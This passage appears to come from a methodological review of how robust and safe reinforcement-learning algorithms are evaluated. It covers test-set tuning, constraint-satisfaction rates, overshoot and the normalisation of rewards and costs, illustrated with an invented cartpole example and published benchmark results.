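These columns, however, cover only data collection. RAMU needs no simulator for its training rollouts, but its designers examined ε by sweeping it in perturbed simulators, which someone with only a real robot couldn't do.

*Position* (2026), which distinguishes solving a simulator from using it as a stand-in for the real world, makes a broader version of this objection. Tuning resets the simulator for every setting and then discards the failed attempts. A system that has to learn in deployment can do neither. The paper gives the example of Rainbow, a game-playing algorithm with 25 settings. Tuning them in a simulator makes Rainbow better at solving that simulator, but a less suitable comparison for an algorithm designed to learn in deployment.

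### Separate environments for tuning

The most direct safeguard is to use separate sets of environments for training, choosing settings and computing the final scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this and adds that new random seeds aren't enough. In a communications network, for example, the final test should contain link failures and high-load days not used in tuning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) asks researchers to state which environments they use for training and which for evaluation, keep the two sets disjoint where possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set.

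For a cartpole, a team could train with the nominal pole, choose ε on carts with altered friction, and vary pole length only in the test. Holding out a whole parameter is stricter than holding out the ends of a range, because the designers can't tune for the kind of change used in the test. The scores will often be lower, but they are more relevant to a user who doesn't know what will change.

The problem extends beyond control policies. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared tuning on a separate validation set with tuning on the test set itself, and found significant overfitting on every benchmark it examined. Comparing a model tuned on a validation set with one tuned on the test set favours the test-tuned model. The paper recommends that researchers disclose test-set tuning.

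### The best of many settings

Tuning inflates scores even when it teaches the designers nothing about the test environments, because the best observed setting is partly the luckiest. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. If *Ḡ*ₕ is the measured average performance with setting *h*, then

E[max *Ḡ*ₕ] ≥ max E[*Ḡ*ₕ]

where both maxima are over the settings tried. In words, the best measured score is on average at least as high as the true score of the best setting.

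The bias from picking the setting with the best test score can be as large as a typical difference between algorithms. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the measured average of each has a standard error of 20 points, which is about right for Algorithm B's average return over the three poles. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten scores will be about 31 points too high on average, nearly as much as B's 33-point lead over A in average return. With 100 settings, the excess is about 50 points.

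A common remedy is to choose settings using one group of training seeds and evaluate them on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) does this for its own method and all baselines, with four seeds for tuning and ten new ones for the reported results. On a benchmark with five related tasks per domain, it tunes on tasks 2 and 4 and uses the chosen settings for all five. The results therefore include the two tasks used for tuning as well as three that were not.

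Retraining with new seeds removes the effect of luck but not the fit to the test environments. In the invented example, retraining the medium-strength version of B with new seeds would still give a long-pole cost of around 98, because the designers chose that strength with the long pole in mind. Only a different test environment would reveal this fit.

Patterson and colleagues also warn that researchers may pick the wrong setting in the first stage. They then measure that setting precisely in the second stage, which makes them too confident that they know the algorithm's best performance.

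### Equal tuning effort

Trying more settings gives an algorithm more chances to do well by luck, so Patterson and colleagues ask for, at a minimum, the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, six values of one algorithm's only parameter can be matched with six combinations of another's two parameters, using three values of one and two of the other. They suggest giving the baselines extra attention, since designers know their own method best. They show that DQN, a standard algorithm, does poorly on a lunar-landing task with settings from another environment and much better after retuning.

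*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) compares algorithms that train policies to attack simulated computer networks, and tunes each algorithm equally, with 250 trials of up to 5 million steps. Each trial's score comes from 100 episodes in freshly generated environments, so a setting can't score well just by suiting a few particular networks, but the tuning can still favor settings that suit the way the generator builds networks.

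By this standard, the effort in Queeney and Benosman's experiment was uneven but small. RAMU had four published values of ε, the adversary had two probabilities across the two papers, and each version of domain randomisation had one training range per machine. All the methods share a policy update, which used default settings from earlier work.

Algorithms can also differ in training time. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, most algorithms based on PPO train for 2 million steps, but those that train against false sensor readings get about 5 million. They kept this difference because it was in the method's original study. One of the algorithms trained for longer did best under altered observations and actions, and the extra training may have contributed.

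### Which checkpoint to score

A training run usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages. Performance can go up and down during training, so the best checkpoint often scores higher than the last. Choosing a checkpoint is another form of tuning, and if researchers choose it by its scores in the perturbed environments, those environments have influenced the policy they then test.

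Chen and colleagues avoid this by freezing the final checkpoint for every algorithm except RFQI, which learns from stored data and trains policies for worst-case physics. They let RFQI keep its original rule of using the best checkpoint because they judged that the common procedure would stop it from working as designed. Choosing among checkpoints could raise RFQI's result, an advantage the other algorithms don't have. The problem would be smaller if the choice used nominal scores rather than scores on the test grid, but either way RFQI's rank deserves more caution than the others.

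### Training ranges in RobustRLlib

A policy frozen before testing may still have trained on conditions similar to those in the tests. In the main comparison, the domain randomisation algorithm for the hopper, half-cheetah and two-legged walker varies gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The tests change the same three factors by 10% to 40%. Of the 72 test settings for these robots, 18 lie exactly at the ends of the training range and 54 lie beyond it. Although the algorithm hasn't trained on those 54 settings, it has trained on variation in the same parameters, which made a large difference in Queeney and Benosman's experiment.

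Chen and colleagues also use two robot tasks, a humanoid walking and an arm opening a drawer. They state that they didn't hold the test conditions for these tasks out of training. PPO and a version of RAMU train on the nominal task, while three other algorithms train with varied conditions.

The humanoid has 31 test conditions: 2 nominal, 6 inside the reference training ranges, 18 on their boundaries and 5 beyond them. The five beyond are:

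| Factor | Training range | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | 1.5 times nominal |
| Forward shift of the centre of mass | Up to 0.10 m | 0.15 m |
| Motor noise | Up to 10% of the motor's limit | 20% |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

The performance score uses only these five, so it measures how well the policies perform outside the training ranges. The safety score is the share of episodes in which the robot stays up for 20 seconds under delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Most of that span lies inside the training range, so any algorithm trained with those delays has an advantage.

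The drawer task has 2 control conditions and 14 that go beyond the training ranges. Each of the 14 moves one factor outside its range while the others keep varying as they did in training. For example, the cabinet's mass varies between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal value in training, but is 0.6 or 1.4 times that value in testing. Domain randomisation opened the drawer as often as SPiDR, a safe algorithm that penalises actions with uncertain outcomes, but only SPiDR ever stayed within the cost budget, which it usually did. Both trained with varied physics, so access to the training ranges doesn't explain this difference. It could explain part of SPiDR's lead over RAMU, which trained only on the nominal task.

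## Measuring safety with constraint satisfaction rates

After running their policies in every test environment, researchers often summarize safety with a satisfaction rate, the percentage of cases in which the cost stays within the budget. These rates can be hard to compare between studies because a case can be a policy, an environment, a single rollout or a combination of these, and the same costs can give very different percentages depending on which is counted.

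A satisfaction rate is an average of yes-or-no answers. Let 1[*C* ≤ *B*] stand for 1 if a cost *C* is at most the budget *B*, and for 0 otherwise. For *N* cases with costs *C*₁ to *C*_N,

rate = (1[*C*₁ ≤ *B*] + 1[*C*₂ ≤ *B*] + … + 1[*C*_N ≤ *B*]) / *N*

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a case or how much to average a case's cost before the comparison. Both choices can change the rate.

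### Four rates from the same costs

The earlier satisfaction rates for the invented data are pooled rates, which count each policy in each environment as one case.

Someone who wants to install one controller on machines with all three poles needs a stricter test, which a policy passes only if it stays within the budget in every environment. Only A3 passes among the A policies, with costs of 70, 85 and 95. B1 and B3 pass among the B policies.

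One can also average over the policies first, then count the environments where the algorithm's mean cost is within the budget. With the short pole, A's policies have costs of 80, 120, 70 and 110. Their mean is 95, so the environment passes even though half of the policies fail in it. B's mean cost with the long pole is 97.5, so that environment also passes, even though B2 and B4 fail.

| Rate | What counts as a case | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
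|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One policy in one environment | 7/12 = 58% | 10/12 = 83% |
| All-environment | One policy, which must pass in every environment | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Environment | One environment, judged by the mean cost of all policies | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |

B is ahead on all three rates, but it could correctly be described as safe 50%, 83% or 100% of the time, depending on which rate is used. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen policy is within the budget in a randomly chosen environment. The all-environment rate is the chance that a randomly chosen policy is within the budget in every environment. The environment rate suits an owner of many machines, each with its own separately trained policy, who cares only about the total cost. It is a poor guide for anyone who will use a single policy, because a cautious policy can offset a dangerous one in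 the mean.

The all-environment rate can never be higher than the pooled rate, but it can be far lower. Suppose ten policies are tested in ten environments and the pooled rate is 80%, which leaves 20 failures. If two policies fail in every environment, the other eight are safe in all of them, and the all-environment rate is also 80%. If every policy fails in two environments, the all-environment rate is 0%. The pooled rate is the same in both cases. A user could solve the first problem by testing the policies and discarding the two that fail, but this wouldn't work in the second case because no policy is safe in every environment.

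The fourth rate, the episode rate, counts single rollouts. Suppose that A3's ten rollouts with the long pole have costs of 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 140. Their mean is 95, so under the pooled rate A3 passes in this environment. But only six of the ten rollouts have a cost of at most 100, so the episode rate is 60%.

The two rates can also disagree in the other direction. A policy with a cost of 20 in nine episodes out of ten and 900 in the tenth has an episode rate of 90%, but its expected cost is 108, which is over the budget. The training problem limits expected cost, so the pooled rate tests whether policies meet the requirement they were trained for. The episode rate may matter more to a user if a single bad episode can break the machine.

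### The cost and the budget need the same units

A policy's cost can be meaningfully compared with the budget only if both are discounted or both are undiscounted. The budget of 100 in Queeney and Benosman's experiment must apply to the undiscounted cost, because every possible policy would satisfy it if costs were discounted by their factor of 0.99.

No single discounted budget is equivalent to the undiscounted one, because discounting gives less weight to late steps. A policy that is unsafe for 100 of its 1,000 steps uses up the undiscounted budget exactly. The discounted sum of those unsafe steps is about 10 if they are spread evenly over the episode and about 63 if they are the first 100 steps. If they are the last 100, it is less than 0.01, so a robot that always falls over at the end of an episode would look almost perfectly safe by the discounted cost.

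Newer benchmarks require the same care. In the robot tasks of Chen and colleagues, the settings for the two safe algorithms include a cost discount of 0.9 and an episode budget of 20. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted sum can't exceed 10, so it would always stay within the budget of 20. The safety score avoids this problem by comparing the budget with the episode's cumulative cost.

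### What the published percentages count

Queeney and Benosman define their safety score as the "percentage of policies that satisfy the safety constraint across all tasks and test environments". This could mean a pooled rate, which counts each policy in each environment as a separate case, or an all-environment rate, which counts a policy as safe only if it satisfies the constraint everywhere. The main text makes the definition less clear by describing RAMU's 80% as a share of test environments. Queeney and colleagues, who use the same definition, describe OTP's 87% as a share of test cases in one place and of test environments in another.

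The all-environment reading can't be right. Each algorithm has 25 policies (five tasks with five training seeds each), so the share that pass in every environment would have to be a multiple of 4%, but several of the published rates, including 51%, 55%, 82% and 87%, are not. The pooled reading is consistent with these rates and with a figure caption that refers to the percentage of policies across test environments.

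The two papers share their tasks, test ranges and budget, so their rates belong in one table:

| Algorithm | Pooled satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| Standard safe algorithm | 51% |
| Domain randomisation, parameter not varied in the tests | 55% |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% |
| Domain randomisation, parameter varied in the tests | 76% |
| RAMU | 80% |
| Adversarial training, 5% | 82% |
| OTP | 87% |
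| Adversarial training, 10% | 88% |

The standard algorithm exceeds the budget in about half of the cases, and most of the robust methods exceed it much less often. RAMU stays within the budget in 80% of cases, but the share of its policies that are safe over the whole test range is at most 80% and may be much smaller.

Methods with similar overall rates can also do well on different tasks. OTP and the stronger form of adversarial training are only one percentage point apart, but adversarial training satisfies the constraint more reliably in the two quadruped tasks and OTP does so in the other three. For a walking robot, the rates for the most similar task are therefore more useful than the overall rates. Domain randomisation with the wrong parameter has a slightly higher overall rate than the standard algorithm (55% compared with 51%), but it broke the constraint in more cases in Cartpole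 Swingup.

### Safe in training, unsafe in the tests

Queeney and colleagues also report how often the policies met the constraint during training in the nominal environment. The rate for the standard safe algorithm was 97%, compared with 51% in the tests, so an engineer who watched only the training run would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

They repeated the comparison with another way of enforcing the constraint. CRPO, the method in their main experiment, switches to lowering the cost as soon as its estimate exceeds the budget. A Lagrangian method instead maximises

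reward − λ(cost − *B*)

where λ is a price on cost that rises while the cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. Because λ changes slowly, the policy can remain over the budget for some time during training.

| Method of enforcing the constraint | Algorithm | Within budget during training | Within budget in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Standard | 97% | 51% |
| CRPO | OTP | 98% | 87% |
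| Lagrangian | Standard | 85% | 62% |
| Lagrangian | OTP | 91% | 92% |

Constraint satisfaction in training didn't predict which method would be safer in the tests. With the Lagrangian method, both algorithms met the constraint less often in training but more often in the tests than with the other method. Queeney and colleagues suggest that the policies may have benefited from exploring more unsafe behaviour during training. However, the two methods differed meaningfully only in Quadruped Walk, so the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from one task.

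The training percentages are shares of training time and include unfinished policies, while the test percentages are shares of policy-environment pairs and include only finished policies. This is why OTP can have a higher rate in altered environments (92%) than in the nominal one (91%). The fall from 97% to 51% therefore does not exactly measure the effect of altered physics, though the physics probably caused most of it, since there were so few violations in the nominal environment. Scoring the finished policies in both the nominal environment and each altered one would give a cleaner comparison.

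### Task success and safety can come apart

Chen and colleagues use an episode rate for a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. An episode is successful if the arm opens the drawer by more than 30 centimetres, and safe if the cumulative cost for approaching or exceeding the joint limits stays below 20. They trained three policies per algorithm and ran each policy for 128 episodes in each of the 14 altered conditions, for a total of 5,376 episodes per algorithm.

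Domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR satisfied the safety constraint in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in 0%. Measuring only task success would have missed this difference.

The comparison shows that a policy can be nearly perfect at its task in unfamiliar conditions and still break a safety limit every time. It doesn't show that randomised training makes a robot unsafe. The domain randomisation algorithm in this test has no cost constraint, so nothing in its training discouraged it from pushing the joints too far. SPiDR also trains with randomised physics but does have a cost constraint.

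If the episode rate is 0%, every episode exceeds the budget, so every average of episodes does too, and the pooled, all-environment and environment rates must also be 0%. SPiDR's episode rate of 84% is harder to interpret. Its expected cost could still be above 20 if the other 16% of episodes had very high costs, and the failures could be spread evenly over the 14 conditions or concentrated in two or three of them.

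In the humanoid task, the two algorithms with the best task performance kept the robot upright under delayed commands in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR had the highest survival rate. Because a fall is a yes-or-no event, the natural safety measure is the share of episodes without one, which requires no budget.

### Misclassification near the budget

The costs in a pooled rate are estimates from a limited number of rollouts. If a policy's true expected cost is close to the budget, a few unusual rollouts can change whether it passes.

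*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect many policies with expected costs near the budget. It calls a problem tempting if some policy that breaks the constraint earns more reward than the best policy that respects it, and proves that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget. The proof allows for a slightly enlarged set of policies.

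Suppose, for example, that the best candidate has an expected cost of 90, and a tempting policy earns more reward at a cost of 190. Using the tempting policy in a random tenth of episodes gives an expected cost of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 190 = 100. This mixture is within the budget and earns more than the candidate, so the candidate wasn't optimal. Mixing policies like this can use any leftover budget to earn more reward.

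Trained policies are not exactly optimal, but the same incentive pushes their costs towards the limit. In the invented data, for example, the A policies have nominal costs of 85 to 95. A small change in the physics is then enough to push such a policy over the limit, and rollout noise can also push its measured cost over.

Suppose that a policy has a true expected cost μ and that the costs of its rollouts have a standard deviation σ. The average of *n* independent rollouts has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and if the averages are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the measured cost exceeds the budget is

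P(measured cost > *B*) ≈ 1 − Φ((*B* − μ)√*n*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With μ = 95, σ = 30 and ten rollouts, the standard error is about 9.5. The budget is only about half a standard error above the true cost, and the policy fails the test about 30% of the time even though it satisfies the constraint. The table gives the chance of a measured failure for other true costs and numbers of rollouts, again with σ = 30.

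| True expected cost | 10 rollouts | 40 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90 | 15% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 95 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 99 | 46% | 42% | 37% |
| 105 | 70% | 85% | 95% |

Averaging over many cases doesn't always cancel out these errors. If all of an algorithm's cases have a true cost of 95, its true rate is 100% but its measured rate will be about 70%. If they all have a true cost of 105, its true rate is 0% but its measured rate will be about 30%.

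They can also make algorithms with the same true rate look different. If the nominal costs in the invented data are the true expected costs, all eight policies satisfy the constraint. With ten new rollouts per policy and σ = 30, however, A's measured rate in the nominal environment would average about 82% and B's more than 99%. B has a larger safety margin, but a reader would wrongly conclude that some of the A policies break the constraint.

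The all-environment rate is even more sensitive, because wrongly judging that a policy violates the constraint in one environment is enough to fail it. A policy with a true cost of 95 in each of ten environments satisfies the constraint in all of them, but with ten rollouts per environment and independent errors, it passes every test only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Adding environments to the family lowers this chance further, even if the policy is within budget in all of them.

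The obvious remedy is to run more rollouts, which takes little compute compared with training another policy. In the example with a true cost of 95, about 100 rollouts reduce the error to 5%. The result will remain uncertain for policies with an expected cost extremely close to the budget, but it also matters less for them, since an expected cost of 99 is hardly safer than one of 101.

Researchers can also count a case as safe only if an upper confidence limit for its cost is within the budget. With ten rollouts and a measured standard deviation of 30, the one-sided 95% limit lies about 17 above the average, so the average would have to be below about 83 to meet a budget of 100. This rule makes unsafe policies unlikely to pass, but it also rejects many safe ones. A third category for undecided cases would separate them from clear failures.

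None of this accounts for the limited number of training runs, which adds its own uncertainty to any claim about the algorithm.

### What a clean record proves

For rare and serious events, such as a fall or a collision, testers often hope to report that none occurred. Ten rollouts without a violation are weak evidence. If each rollout has a violation probability *p*, the chance of ten clean rollouts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

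*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a policy completes ten test episodes without violating a constraint, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation probabilities above about 26%. A policy that violates a constraint in one episode out of five would still complete ten episodes without a violation about 11% of the time.

For larger numbers of rollouts, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*.

| Rollouts without a violation | Upper 95% limit on the violation probability |
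|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Chen and colleagues use 128 episodes per condition for the drawer. Even if a policy violated no constraints in those episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as about one in 43 episodes. That rate may be acceptable for a joint limit in a simulator but not for a machine that works near people.

The limits assume independent rollouts of one policy in one environment. If ten rollouts from each of ten environments are pooled and all 100 are clean, the average violation probability over the ten environments is at most about 3%, but the probability in any single environment could still be as high as 26%. Getting a tighter limit for one environment, such as the one with the long pole, requires many rollouts in that environment.

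### How far over the budget

All satisfaction rates ignore the size of a violation. In the invented data, policy A2 exceeds the budget by 80 with the long pole and policy B4 by 5, but each counts as one failure. This matters in the published results, where domain randomisation with the wrong parameter satisfied the constraint slightly more often than the standard algorithm but had 2% higher cost.

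Mankowitz and colleagues, in their 2020 work on constraints, measure the size directly. Their overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't:

overshoot = max(0, *C̄* − *B*)

The five failures of the A policies exceed the budget by 20, 10, 30, 80 and 60, for a mean overshoot of 16.7 across all 12 cases. The two failures of the B policies exceed it by 15 and 5, for a mean of 1.7. A fails two and a half times as often as B, but its mean overshoot is ten times as large.

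The order of averaging also matters here. If researchers average the policies' costs in each environment before computing the overshoot, B's mean cost is within the budget with every pole, so its overshoot is zero. A's overshoot falls from 16.7 to 13.8 because the cautious policies with the short pole offset the others.

To combine safety and performance in one number, Mankowitz and colleagues subtract a multiple of the overshoot from the return:

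penalised return = *R* − *w* × overshoot

They measure cost per step and set *w* = 1,000. Since an episode has 1,000 steps, each unit of excess cost in an episode cancels one unit of return. The table shows their results for four versions of D4PG, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over six tasks and over altered environments held out of training.

| Version of D4PG | Return | Overshoot per step | Penalised return |
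|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained but not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 491 |
| Robust in return only | 708 | 0.17 | 542 |
| Robust in cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 579 |
| Robust in both | 734 | 0.10 | 635 |

The version that is robust in both has the highest return and the lowest overshoot, so it ranks first whatever the weight. It is still far from safe. An overshoot of 0.10 per step means 100 units of excess cost per episode, about as much as the entire limit in the tasks the paper describes, and a satisfaction rate wouldn't have shown the size of that excess.

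The order of the two middle versions depends on the weight. The version that is robust in return earns about 23 points more, while the version that is robust in cost has about 0.06 less overshoot. Their penalised returns are equal at a weight of about 390, so robustness in cost looks more valuable at *w* = 1,000 but would look less valuable at *w* = 300. No experiment can settle which weight is right, because the weight is the amount of return a user would give up to avoid a unit of excess cost. Publishing return and overshoot separately, as Mankowitz and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weight.

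Overshoot based on average cost is zero whenever a policy's average is within the budget, even if some episodes exceed it. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) instead applies the limit to each episode, treating any cost below the budget as equal to the budget, so low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. The paper uses discounted sums of costs, but the idea works equally well for total costs. In the ten rollouts of A3 with the long pole, the average cost is 95, which gives an overshoot of zero. Four of the rollouts exceed the budget, by 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the mean excess per episode is 10.

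Satisfaction rates and overshoot cannot show that a policy is too cautious, because both treat any cost within the budget as fully safe. In a walking task with altered thigh lengths, Mankowitz and colleagues found that their robust policies had costs well below the budget, and they suggest that such policies may be overly conservative. Reporting the average cost next to the budget for each environment makes this unused margin visible.

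## Normalising reward and cost

Every cost can be compared with a safety budget, but returns have no natural reference point because their size depends on each task's reward function. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, an expert policy for the half-cheetah has a return of about 12,135. In the U-shaped maze, the score is the number of goals the robot reaches in 300 steps, and the robot's speed limits the score to about 5.5. The reaching arm is penalised for its distance from the goal, so its best possible return is 0.

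A plain average over these three tasks would mostly reflect the half-cheetah score. A 1% improvement on the half-cheetah adds about 121 points, while the gap between a random policy and the upper limit is only about 5 points in the maze and 8 for the arm. Even tasks with the same limits can be hard to compare. In all five tasks in Queeney and Benosman, returns lie between 0 and 1,000, but a return of 600 could be close to the best achievable in one task and mediocre in another.

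Researchers therefore normalise returns before averaging them. The table gives three ways to do this. In the table, *R̄*(*a*, *t*, *e*) is the average return of algorithm *a* on task *t* in environment *e*.

| Normalisation | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ratio | *R̄*(*a*, *t*, *e*) / *R̄*(baseline, *t*, *e*) | Reward compared with a reference algorithm under the same conditions |
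| Fixed scale | 100(*R̄*(*a*, *t*, *e*) − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min) | Position between two reference scores for the task |
| Retention | *R̄*(*a*, *t*, *e*) / *R̄*(*a*, *t*, nominal) | Share of an algorithm's own nominal performance that remains |

An algorithm can score well under one normalisation formula and badly under another, so a normalised score means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

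### Ratios to a baseline

In the invented data, Algorithm A has average returns of 680, 900 and 200 with the short, nominal and long poles, and Algorithm B has 700, 830 and 350. Dividing one by the other in each environment gives:

| | Short pole | Nominal pole | Long pole | Mean of the ratios | Ratio of the overall means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B relative to A | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
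| A relative to B | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With A as the baseline, B's reward is 23% higher if we divide by A's return in each environment before averaging, and 6% higher if we average first. Both figures are weighted averages of the same three ratios. The first gives each environment equal weight. The second weights each environment by A's return there, which gives 38% to the short pole, 51% to the nominal pole and only 11% to the long pole, where B has its large lead.

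The mean of the ratios also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. With B as the baseline, A scores 0.88, the inverse of which is 1.14, so B's lead shrinks from 23% to 14% although the returns are the same. The ratio of the overall means doesn't have this problem, since 0.95 is the inverse of 1.06 apart from rounding.

The shift always goes in the same direction. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the ratios of B to A, all positive, then

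mean(*x*) × mean(1/*x*) ≥ 1

with equality only when all the ratios are the same. Averaging ratios therefore favours whichever algorithm is not the baseline. Suppose one algorithm earns 100 and 400 in two environments, and another earns 200 in both. The second has ratios of 2 and 0.5 to the first, for a mean of 1.25. The first has ratios of 0.5 and 2 to the second, also for a mean of 1.25. Each appears to be 25% better than the other.

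### The dispute over means

Computer engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they compared machines by running a set of programs and dividing each running time by that of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. For *n* ratios this is

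G = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean of the ratios is (1.03 × 0.92 × 1.75)^(1/3), or about 1.18, for B relative to A and about 0.84 for A relative to B. Before rounding, the two values are exact inverses. The baseline cancels out because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the two geometric means. For the same reason, a reader can change the baseline of a published table by division, which isn't possible with arithmetic means of ratios.

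Two years later, Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". He defined the faster computer as the one that finishes the same work in less time. He therefore argued that a summary of running times should be proportional to the total time, which the geometric mean is not. He recommended normalising only after combining the raw results.

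To make the point, Smith reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article. It has two programs, which make up 60% and 40% of the workload, and three processors:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

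Processor Y takes the longest, but the geometric mean makes it look the fastest. Smith notes that Fleming and Wallace recommend the arithmetic mean for raw times like these, so he objects to their advice on normalised results.

The same reversal can happen with returns. Suppose one algorithm earns 900 and 100 in two environments and another earns 400 and 300. The second has the higher geometric mean, 346 against 300, but earns 30% less reward in total if the two environments are equally common. Returns add up as running times do, at least within one task, so Smith's argument applies to them too. If the three poles in the invented data are equally common, B will earn 6% more total reward than A, not 18% or 23%.

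The geometric mean can still be justified. Mashey, in *Summarizing Benchmarks Is No Mean Feat*, argues that the dispute has lasted because the participants relied on algebra rather than statistics. He cites growing evidence that ratios of processor performance are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The geometric mean is then a natural summary, because it is the average of the logarithms converted back to a ratio. *War of the Benchmark Means* (2014) adds that a benchmark suite can be a sample from a larger population of programs. The goal is then to estimate how two machines typically compare on a program from that population, not to predict the total time for a known workload.

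For control policies, this reasoning fits a test family of random draws better than a sweep or a grid, whose designers chose the environments deliberately. It also requires the ratios to be roughly lognormal, and three environments are too few to show that they are. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, points out that for three or more computers, generally no real workload would give the same comparison as the geometric mean. It recommends measuring a real workload and weighting the programs by how often people use them, which agrees with the earlier argument for weighting test environments by their probability in use.

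Smith's advice is also limited here because a half-cheetah's return and a maze robot's goal count have no common unit, whereas running times are all in seconds. Researchers can average over environments within a task and then divide by the baseline, but they must still normalise before averaging over tasks.

### Where ratios break down

An extra point of return for B adds 1/200 to its ratio with the long pole and 1/900 with the nominal pole, so the mean of the ratios gives a point four and a half times as much weight in the environment where the baseline does worst. If A had earned 20 instead of 200 with the long pole, B's ratio there would be 17.5. The mean of the ratios would rise from 1.23 to 6.48, and the geometric mean from 1.18 to 2.55, without any change in B. The ratio of the overall means would rise only from 1.06 to 1.18.

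Perturbed environments are meant to make some policies fail, so the baseline can be expected to fail in some of them. Readers who see only the average ratio of the new algorithm's return to the baseline's can't tell whether the algorithm is somewhat better everywhere or much better in one environment where the baseline earns almost nothing. Publishing the ratio for each environment solves this, and including the baseline's raw return shows which ratios have a very small denominator.

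Costs have the opposite problem, because the denominator is smallest where the baseline is safest. Suppose the baseline has costs of 2, 150 and 200 in three environments and a new algorithm has costs of 10, 75 and 100. The new algorithm halves the cost in the two environments where the baseline exceeds the budget of 100, and both algorithms are well within the budget in the first. The cost ratios are 5, 0.5 and 0.5, so their mean is 2, which looks like a doubling of cost even though the total cost fell by 47%.

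The cost ratio is undefined in any environment where the baseline has zero cost. If the new algorithm has zero cost in even one environment, the geometric mean of its ratios is zero, however high its costs are elsewhere. Adversarial training had near-zero test costs in the quadruped tasks of Queeney and colleagues, so using it as the baseline there would give the other algorithms enormous cost ratios.

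Dividing costs by the safety budget avoids these problems, since the budget is never zero in these tasks and is the same for every algorithm. For the invented data it gives:

| Mean cost divided by the budget | Short pole | Nominal pole | Long pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Algorithm B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The values show that A's average cost with the long pole is 41% over the budget. B's costs are 0.71, 0.79 and 0.69 times A's. These ratios are so similar that the order of averaging hardly matters, and all the methods above give 0.72 or 0.73.

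Reward ratios are also misleading when returns are negative. In the pushing task of Chen and colleagues, a random policy has a return of about −146 and a trained one about −24. An algorithm with a return of −25 is much better than a baseline with −50, but the ratio of 0.5 makes it look half as good.

More generally, a ratio of returns is meaningful only if a return of zero is meaningful. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of the invented task would not change how the policies behave, but it would raise every return by 1,000 and lower B's long-pole ratio from 1.75 to 1.125 (1,350/1,200). A zero return is fairly easy to interpret in the suite that Queeney and Benosman used, where a policy gets between 0 and 1 per step. The zero point is often arbitrary in tasks that subtract penalties or add a bonus for every step a robot stays upright.

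### The published ratios

Queeney and Benosman divide each algorithm's reward and cost by the standard safe algorithm's average in the same task and test environment, then combine the results into one average normalised reward and one average normalised cost per algorithm. Queeney and colleagues do the same in the companion paper on OTP. The algorithms in the last two rows of the table use the Lagrangian method instead of CRPO, but their scores are also relative to the standard algorithm with CRPO.

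| Algorithm | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe algorithm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| OTP | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Domain randomisation, parameter varied in the tests | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, parameter not varied in the tests | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training, 5% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial training, 10% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
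| Standard safe algorithm, Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| OTP, Lagrangian | 1.05 | 0.25 |

Cost varies much more than reward across the algorithms. Every algorithm except the stronger form of adversarial training is between 0% and 14% above the baseline in reward, while costs range from a quarter of the baseline's to slightly above it. Domain randomisation has the highest reward, but its cost is about twice that of OTP.

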